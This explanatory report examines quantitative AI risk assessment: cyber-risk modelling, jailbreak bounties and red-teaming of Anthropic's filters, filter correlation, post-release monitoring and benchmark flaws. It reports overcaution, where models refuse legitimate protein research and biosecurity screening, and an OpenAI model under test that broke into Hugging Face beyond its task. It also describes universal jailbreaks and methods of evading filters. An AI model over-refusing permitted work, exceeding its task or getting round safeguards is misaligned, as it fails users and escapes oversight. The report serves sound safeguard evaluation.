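SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as risk indicators. BountyBench consists of real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the best AI of the time than when they used no AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs.

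The researchers found no general answer to whether AI mainly increases the number of attacks or makes them more effective. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per attack each mattered a lot in some scenarios and little in others. AI also did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

These findings are much less solid than they look, because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part, and each had to make 50 estimates twice. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

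In the ransomware scenario, where the two sets of estimates can be compared, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The method multiplies these figures together, so the differences build up, and in some cases the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's. The results for the other eight scenarios could therefore be far too low.

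The apparent reductions in risk from AI in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, a possibility raised in the language model's explanations. But the model's estimates also tended to have narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those the researchers had used for the risk without AI. Cutting off a range's long upper tail lowers its average, so part of the reduction came from how the model's estimates represented uncertainty.

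Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, because determined users could get round most safeguards, and they left out improvements in defence. A developer therefore can't use the published results to work out how strong its own safeguards must be. The "best AI of the time" also means the best as of October 2025, when the leading model solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks.

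GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026 by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, is a smaller application that is closer to a release decision. It estimates what would happen if AI that could help criminals develop data-destroying worms became widely available. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. In that scenario, the experts' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI concludes that companies should test for this capability. The estimate gives a reason to act, but the experts disagreed about which safeguards or release policies would reduce the risk most.

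### Value at risk and continual estimates

Banks often summarise their exposure as value at risk, the loss they expect not to exceed, with a given probability, over a given period. If a bank's yearly value at risk is €2 million at the 95 per cent level, it expects to lose more than that in one year out of twenty. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, applies the idea to AI. He divides AI risk into data protection, fairness, accuracy, robustness and information security, and wants organisations to develop metrics for each. In one example, an organisation accepts at most a 40 per cent chance that somebody could identify a person in its training data. A dataset of five people fails because only one of them is 51, so anyone who knows his age can identify him with certainty.

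Value at risk would give a company's board a figure in a unit it understands. But it does not show how bad losses could be in the one year in twenty when they exceed that figure, which matters most for catastrophic risks. Harm to people's rights is also hard to price, and Enríquez suggests instead estimating the sanctions that data protection authorities would impose. A harm that regulators don't punish would then be valued at zero, however serious it was for the person affected.

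Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, are more concerned that estimates go out of date. They propose software that monitors an AI system in use and continually predicts how the system will interact with its environment. When the system behaves unexpectedly, the software estimates whether the cause lies in the data, the hardware or the model, and updates a risk estimate for each. It then adjusts how the system uses that component to keep the risk within a budget.

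This would connect measurement to treatment more directly than any of the frameworks for frontier models. However, the software infers the state of the three components from behaviour rather than observing harm or its probability, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible. They prove that the approach can keep risk within budget, but only under assumptions that an operator would have to check for its own system.

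### Are words safer than numbers?

Organisations that don't trust numerical estimates often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green, amber or red. Enríquez considers these matrices ineffective and out of place in a field that already uses quantitative metrics.

A risk matrix can rank one risk above another that has a much larger expected loss. A hypothetical matrix has two levels of likelihood, "unlikely" (up to 10 per cent) and "possible" (10 to 50 per cent), and two levels of severity, "moderate" (€1 million to €10 million) and "severe" (€10 million to €100 million). The cell for possible and severe risks is red, the one for unlikely and moderate risks is green, and the other two are amber. A 9 per cent chance of losing €90 million is amber. An 11 per cent chance of losing €11 million is red, so the organisation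 would deal with it first, even though the expected loss from the amber risk is almost seven times as large.

The matrix still passes a test that Enríquez quotes from Louis Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices*. The test requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. This rules out the worst mistakes but allows errors between neighbouring categories, where many decisions about priorities fall.

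Severity levels can also have gaps between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used severity levels with detailed descriptions. But after the researchers raised the minimum for a catastrophic financial loss to $100 billion, the level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither.

Still, a matrix can be useful if its levels have numerical limits. Touzet and colleagues note that precise figures are not always feasible, and give the UK's National Risk Register as an example of a compromise. The register uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks, with a range of probabilities for each level of likelihood. Readers can then at least check a rating against events. Without such ranges, two people can agree that a risk is "unlikely" when one means 1 per cent and the other means 20.

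### What could make the numbers wrong

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use "state of the art" methods for risk modelling but does not define them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and several of the people behind SaferAI's method co-wrote it.

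One difficulty is the lack of data on the harms that matter most. According to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about ten thousand times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incidents, but there is so little data on biological weapons that estimates depend mainly on expert opinion. If a type of attack has never happened, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero.

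Breaking the scenario into steps helps to some extent, because an unprecedented disaster may begin with ordinary events. Criminals often break into company networks, for example, even though they have never blacked out a country. The 1975 nuclear study used such steps to estimate the probabilities of accidents that had not occurred. However, Jackson and colleagues note that the nuclear methods assume engineers can specify in advance how a system may fail, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that people use for almost anything.

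Experts also disagree, and some make mistakes. In SaferAI's study, one expert's figure for the risk with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Estimates of quantities varied much more than estimates of probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The numbers are therefore least certain for the most capable models.

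Fabien, a commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, doubts that it helps to ask experts about individual steps. He would show them the model and ask them to estimate the yearly damage directly. Experts can then consider that profitable attacks attract more criminals and that companies improve their defences after heavy losses, both of which SaferAI's calculation leaves out. He argues that if experts agree on the steps but not on the total, the calculation merely hides their disagreement.

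The researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones may lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. They also want to identify where the risk comes from, which they couldn't do from a single total. But they concede that the gains from narrow questions may be lost when they combine the answers, and they hope to compare the two approaches. Until someone makes that comparison, it would be sensible to ask both kinds of question and investigate any large differences between the answers.

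Critics of numerical estimates also worry about false precision, since a figure of $1.3 billion looks more reliable than it is. Giving a range helps, but SaferAI's ranges reflect only how unsure the experts are about the figures in the calculation. They don't allow for a missing step or a wrong assumption, so the true uncertainty is larger.

An estimate of average harm can also miss rare disasters. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks cost €50,000 each and the other costs €500 million. That one attack causes about ten times as much harm as all the others combined, yet an expert who pictures a typical attack will leave it out. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

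The range around a risk estimate reflects only the scenarios included in it. SaferAI's nine scenarios all have human attackers, although experts had suggested to SaferAI that an AI agent might itself become the attacker. The researchers acknowledged that their selection favoured familiar scenarios, but thought this might be justified because novel ones would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. In July 2026, seven months after they published the method, the model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't prove them wrong about novel scenarios' share of the total risk, but their calculation would not have predicted this one, whatever benchmark scores were entered.

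The best defence of numerical estimates is that people can use them without trusting the totals. In the ransomware example, the safeguard that stops 80 per cent of the assistance leaves half as many additional attacks as the one that stops 60 per cent, whether criminals make 300 attempts a year or 3,000. A developer can therefore choose between the safeguards without knowing the number of attempts. It can also see which assumption affects the result most and investigate that one first. SaferAI considers its results suitable for this kind of comparison, such as deciding which risks to deal with first, though its language model's errors could distort the ranking as well as the totals.

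A decision to release a model is different, because the developer has to compare the total number of additional successes with a tolerance. With 300 attempts, the weaker safeguard would leave about 5, well within the tolerance of 10. With 3,000 attempts, even the stronger safeguard would leave 24, which exceeds it. If a developer can't tell which number of attempts is more realistic, it should base the decision on the high end of the range, or release the model to fewer people and count the attempts.

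For loss of control over a model, even the comparison is difficult. SaferAI designed its method to cover this risk too, but its researchers now say they are pursuing a very different and more qualitative approach to it. There is no baseline, because a model can't escape control in a world without AI. The number of attempts also depends on how often the model tries to do something it shouldn't, rather than on how many criminals there are. A benchmark of hacking tasks doesn't measure how often a model tries.

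## How is the effect of a treatment measured?

In the ransomware example, a developer could release its model if a safeguard stopped 80 per cent of attempts to get help, but not if it stopped only 60 per cent. Both percentages were assumptions. A real developer has to measure how many attempts its safeguard stops, and can use the result as a control indicator.

Before release, the developer can't observe the residual risk, because no criminal has used the model yet. The developer estimates it from the untreated risk and from how well the safeguard works, so an error in either one carries over to the estimate. If the model would add 80 successful attacks a year without the safeguard, not the estimated 40, the residual risk is twice as large as estimated, however carefully the developer tested the safeguard.

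### Safeguards off and safeguards on

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what someone could get from it after stealing the weights or bypassing the filters, while testing it with the safeguards on shows what people can get from the product the developer plans to sell.

Suppose a model answers 45 of 50 dangerous questions with its safeguards off and 2 with them on. The safeguards appear to block 96 per cent of the answers. But the testers asked each question plainly, which a determined criminal would not do. If testers spend a day trying to get past the safeguards and obtain 20 answers, the safeguards block only 56 per cent. The 56 per cent figure is the relevant one for deliberate misuse, while the 96 per cent figure is closer to what happens when an ordinary user asks a dangerous question out of curiosity.

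A developer that tests a model only with safeguards on, and gets no dangerous answers, can't tell whether the model is unable to produce them or the safeguards are blocking them. If the safeguards are blocking them, someone who finds a new way past the safeguards could get those answers.

The unprotected model must also have no safeguards left. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a version trained to answer every request. If only the filters are switched off, the model may still refuse some requests because of its earlier training, and the test would then understate the untreated risk.

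### Misses and false alarms

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Making the filter stricter lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate, and making it more lenient does the opposite. The miss rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a filter's effect, since a filter that blocks every request has a miss rate of zero.

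A developer can compare filters fairly by setting them to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, then measuring how many attacks succeed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They adjusted each filter until it refused 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. They then ran the filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information. With one of the best filters, about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. This method is useful for choosing between designs, but the recorded attackers were not responding to the filter under test, whereas a real attacker who fails will try something else.

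Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Imagine a service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent blocks 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the blocked requests are harmful, so the developer shouldn't ban a user because of a single alarm.

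### Paying people to break the safeguard

Because attackers adapt, developers also hire experts to attack their safeguards and record how long a successful attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, does the same. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they took to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI reports this increase only for certain models and categories of request, and its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

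A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a weakness. It brings in more attackers than a developer could employ and can continue after release. Anthropic used one to test four successive filter systems. Participants tried to obtain detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and Cunningham and colleagues counted a finding as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

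| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that checks each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

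Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours. None of them obtained answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. The reduction in computing overhead is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1 per cent for the new system.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk findings on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards during the series, and the filters protected different models.

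The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. The new rate is only about a third lower than that of the earlier system in their own table, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The result of a bounty also depends on who takes part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A developer that had relied on the bounty would have overestimated the safeguard. A failure to find jailbreaks is good evidence only if capable people tried hard, so a developer should report who attacked the system, for how long and for what reward.

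Methods of getting past a filter can make the model's answers worse, so the answers that get through may be less useful than they seem. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science exam using two methods of evading the earlier filters. The model normally scored 74 per cent, but it scored only 32 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other. Developers therefore need to grade the answers that get through as well as count them.

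### From hours to residual risk

A developer can't decide whether to release a model just from knowing that a safeguard takes 30 hours to defeat. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve and against whom. They then list the safeguards, gather evidence about them, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders gather the evidence or at least review it.

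These steps do not specify how many hours are enough. On this question, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points to the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, whose authors include AISI staff.

Clymer and colleagues convert hours into risk with what they call an uplift model. They estimate how much time an attack takes and how much time people are willing to spend on one. The following figures are invented, and assume that everyone who puts in the hours succeeds:

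| Situation | Hours an attack takes | People willing to spend that long in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 400 | 10 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 60 |
| Assistant with safeguards that take 150 hours to defeat | 250 | 20 |

The assistant adds 50 attacks a year without safeguards and 10 with them. The 150 hours come from red-teaming, but the last column comes from expert judgement about criminals. The estimate of residual risk is only as reliable as that judgement, which no test of the safeguard can improve.

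The effect also depends on whether each attacker has to repeat the work. If the first person to spend 150 hours posts the method online, the others can copy it in minutes, and the number of added attacks returns to nearly 50. Hours of red-teaming measure the effort needed to find a weakness, but they are a much poorer measure of the effort others need to exploit it afterward.

Some safeguards are easier to test separately. If a developer banned its testers every time they triggered an alarm, the testers would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting the testers continue but adding time to their score for each ban they would have received. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines how much time to add.

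Their argument covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and it holds only if the testers are more competent than those novices. It would not justify a release if the main danger came from experts or states. Treatments aimed at a model's own tendencies need different tests, because the model may respond to being tested.

### Why two filters may be no better than one

Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, of harmful requests get through. If both filters miss the same requests, 10 per cent get through, the same as with one filter.

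Most pairs are somewhere in between. For two filters with the same miss rate *m*, and a correlation *r* between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both filters miss 3.7 per cent of the requests, almost four times the 1 per cent expected if the errors were independent. A developer that multiplies the two miss rates without measuring the correlation could badly underestimate the residual risk. The simplest check is to run both filters on the same harmful requests and count the ones that both miss.

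Filters that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared text filters, which read the conversation, with a probe, a simple formula that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text filter's scores than two text filters' scores were with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and a text filter stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two text filters. They chose the best weights for the averages on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

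How a developer connects the filters matters just as much. To save money, it may send a request to the second filter only if the first one flags it, and block the request only if both do. A harmful request then gets through if either filter misses it. Two independent filters that each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests would together miss 19 per cent, nearly twice as many as one filter alone. The first filter has to be very sensitive, which is practical because its false alarms only lead to a second check. In Anthropic's final system, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage.

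The chance that someone gets past both filters also depends on how many attempts they make. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans that person after 10 attempts, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent. A ban can therefore reduce the risk more than a better filter, provided banned users can't easily return.

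### Measuring after release

Tests before release can't show how thousands of people will use a system or how attackers will change their methods. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, divide monitoring after release into six categories. For the imaginary bank's loan assistant, they might look like this:

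| Category | What the bank could measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of answers that are wrong, compared with the test before release |
| Operational | Outages and slow responses |
| Human factors | How often reviewers approve an answer without opening the contract |
| Security | Attempts to obtain another customer's data |
| Compliance | Whether the assistant gives the warnings the law requires |
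| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers end up with more expensive loans |

The human factors row is the most direct test of the bank's treatment, because the assistant's error rate could stay the same while tired reviewers let more of the errors through.

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers to identify what makes monitoring difficult. Participants complained that there were no trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to monitor. Many organisations also lack a baseline and a limit on how far performance may move from it. If the bank finds 2 per cent of answers wrong in March, it needs a baseline to know whether anything has changed and a limit to know whether to act.

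Often nobody knows which answers were wrong, because a specialist has to check them, which is slow and expensive. The pop-up surveys that companies use instead mostly attract unhappy customers. Records may be scattered across several suppliers' systems. More detailed records would help, but they contain customers' private information. The report collects experts' views and doesn't measure how common each obstacle is, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence about the state of the industry.

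### What incidents add

Incident reports are the only one of these measurements that starts from actual harm. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, includes an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. No attacker was involved in 95 per cent of them. This is a good reason not to leave incidents entirely to a security team that looks for intruders, although the data predate today's chatbots and agents.

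Incident counts are a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. They depend on what journalists notice, as participants in the 2025 workshops pointed out, and they usually don't include how many tasks the system handled. Ten incidents in 1,000 tasks is a much higher rate than ten in 10 million. Reports may also fall because users have stopped complaining.

Good incident records let the developer see whether a safeguard failed, caught the problem too late or was never switched on. More than 400 people took part in the May workshop, which dealt with this need. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November. ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI.) NIST plans to update its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, and lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing as areas for further work.

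According to MeriTalk, the updated guide may have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which capable agents go beyond their task during training or testing, as OpenAI's model did when it broke into Hugging Face. Neither plan has a deadline, so organisations can't yet use them to decide which records to keep.

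### When field results should reopen a decision

Rao and colleagues say it is unsettled what should trigger a new evaluation after release. For misuse, Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer not release a model whose estimated risk is above its limit, keep testing the safeguards after release, and repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate reaches the limit.

The third rule requires a forecast, because repairs take time. In the invented example above, the protected assistant adds 10 attacks a year and the unprotected one adds 50. Suppose someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguards completely. If the developer needs a month to repair them, the assistant adds about 13 attacks that year. If it needs three months, the assistant adds 20. With a tolerance of 15 attacks a year, the safeguards are acceptable only in the first case. The developer should measure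 its response time too, for instance by staging a drill.

Field results can also undermine a decision without changing the number it relied on. Suppose the bank releases its assistant only for questions where a mistake would do little harm, then finds that a third of customers use it to ask about repayment fees. The error rate may be what the bank expected, but the consequences of an error are worse than it assumed. The bank would notice this only if it had written down the assumption and checked it. The EU's Model Report similarly includes the conditions under which a developer's justification would no longer hold.

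Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so the decision can't be reversed. One participant in NIST's workshops described such models as "impossible to retract". The evidence before release has to be stronger than for a reversible decision, because later monitoring can reveal a mistake but not undo it.

### Side effects

A safeguard can also do harm, most obviously by refusing legitimate requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 research prompts about designing proteins. The prompts came in groups of three, with the same task for a harmless protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a protein from a toxin or a tightly regulated microbe. The share of prompts that a model refused outright ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

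The refusal rate alone doesn't show which models are well calibrated. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, which here is the share of high-risk prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 90 per cent of high-risk prompts and 10 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.8, while a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions without getting better at catching high-risk prompts. Half of the 18 frontier models sometimes expressed reservations about a high-risk prompt and then helped anyway, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

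These results come from a company that works in the field and wants models to cooperate with biologists. More importantly, Weidener and colleagues describe the prompts as legitimate research, so refusing even the high-risk ones isn't clearly right. A protein that binds to a toxin might be a first step towards an antidote. J measures whether a model distinguishes between the categories, but someone still has to decide which ones it should refuse.

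A model's caution can also hinder safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models had to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless sequences. Its measured accuracy therefore applies only to the roughly half of the sequences it examined, and a laboratory that relied on it would need another way to check the rest.

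An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text filters did. If one request in 1,000 came from a biologist, and only biologists were refused, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean that half of biologists' requests were refused. Developers should measure refusals separately for the groups most likely to ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

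A safeguard may move a risk instead of reducing it. A criminal blocked by one developer can switch to a rival's model or to one with published weights. Rao and colleagues note that staff may use AI through their personal accounts even when they have an approved tool. If an employer makes the approved tool too restrictive, it could record fewer incidents while more confidential data leaves the company. To detect this, it would have to look outside the tool, for instance by surveying staff anonymously or checking how much company traffic goes to other AI services.

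## How much can a test score tell a decision-maker?

Most estimates of an AI risk, and of how well a safeguard reduces it, start from a test score. A score can be wrong even if the model does nothing to distort it. Errors can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so a decision-maker needs to know which to expect.

### When correct work counts as a failure

SWE-bench Verified shows that a carefully built test can lack construct validity. OpenAI published this set of 500 programming problems in 2024, after expert engineers had filtered faulty problems out of an older set. Developers used it to measure how well models do software engineering on their own, a capability OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework.

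Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it stood before the issue was addressed, and writes a change. The model passes only if the changed code passes all of a set of hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a model could fix the problem and still fail because it chose another name. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests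 checked for things the description did not mention. For one of these problems, the original repair fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements might score only 84 per cent. The best models' scores had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which looked like a slowdown. Much of that slowdown may have been due to the limit the flawed problems placed on scores.

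A second flaw, known as contamination, raised scores. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, so models can learn them in training. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the model recalled from the software's release notes. There is no reason to expect the two flaws to cancel out, so the score could be too high for one model and too low for another.

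OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. Some tests were again too strict, while others were too lenient and passed incomplete work. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents.

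The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 per cent of the benchmark. Some of those passes may reflect good work, but the score alone doesn't show how many.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that a model often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. A decision-maker should ask whether anyone has read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. This matters more for a safety decision than for marketing, and OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

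Keeping test questions secret helps prevent contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified thoroughly because it had the problems, tests and reference solutions. An independent auditor would need similar access to a secret test.

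### Deciding what the score is for

Many of these problems are easier to notice if testers first write down what they want to know. NIST recommends this in its draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI*, reports that evaluators should document the capability they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should then say whether a benchmark measures that capability directly or is only a proxy.

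Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can repair software without human help, because that ability would bring the model closer to automating AI research. SWE-bench Verified is a proxy for software repair and a more distant proxy for automating AI research. If the developer had defined success as "the user's problem is fixed", it would have been obvious that a test that fails a model over the name of a function measures something else.

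The draft also covers running the tests and reporting the results. Its advice includes giving confidence intervals, not claiming more than the benchmark supports, and preventing models from cheating, for instance by looking up answers online. Blocking internet access may make a test less realistic, since many real users have it, but allowing access may mean the test measures how well the model looks up answers.

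NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NIST AI 800-2 was still a draft in June, so an organisation that cites it should not present it as settled guidance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls the draft's three-stage structure well designed and presents the researchers' own findings on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters because two agents that each complete 80 per cent of their tasks can fail in very different ways.

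### Eighty per cent of which questions?

If the imaginary bank's loan assistant answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, the bank knows how the assistant did on those questions, but it wants to know how the assistant will do on the questions customers ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

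Suppose the bank asks each of the 100 questions ten times. The assistant answers 80 of them correctly every time and the other 20 wrongly every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 per cent, with almost no uncertainty. But the questions are only a sample of what customers might ask, and the 95 per cent interval for generalised accuracy runs from about 71 to 87 per cent. Asking the same questions another ten times wouldn't narrow that interval, so the bank needs new questions.

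If the assistant instead answers each question correctly eight times out of ten, its average is the same, but repeating the questions is much more informative. With 1,000 answers, the interval for generalised accuracy narrows to about 77 to 82 per cent.

The two assistants also need different treatment. If the errors are concentrated in a few subjects, the bank can send questions on those subjects to human advisers, but if they are spread evenly, staff have to review every answer.

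Real benchmarks show the same contrast. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, compares two groups of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent on both. The models answered any single table question more consistently than a logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions than across the logic ones.

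To separate these kinds of variation, Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), a statistical method that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI testing. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer, *p*, depends on the AI model and the question as follows:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 50 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 2. The statistician estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from many models' answers, and treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population.

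NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from a simple average, usually with narrower intervals. The method's estimates of question difficulty can also help identify faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Either different things are hard for models than for people, or some of the labels were wrong.

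The method relies on more assumptions than an average does. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them. However, no formula can correct for questions that don't resemble the intended use.

The distinction between performance on a fixed benchmark and performance on similar questions matters most when a decision-maker is comparing two models. One model can be significantly better on the benchmark without being significantly better on similar questions. If a bank pays more for the higher-scoring model, the difference in scores could be due to luck in the choice of questions.

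### What no failures can show

Testers often look for failures so rare that they see none. Suppose the clinic tests its email assistant on 300 tasks and it never discloses a patient's record. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the assistant failed in 1 per cent of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the clinic can rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent, but not a lower one.

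Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

highest failure rate still compatible with the test ≈ 3 / number of trials without a failure

The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*. When *p* is small, the solution is roughly −ln(0.05)/*n*, and −ln(0.05) is very close to 3.

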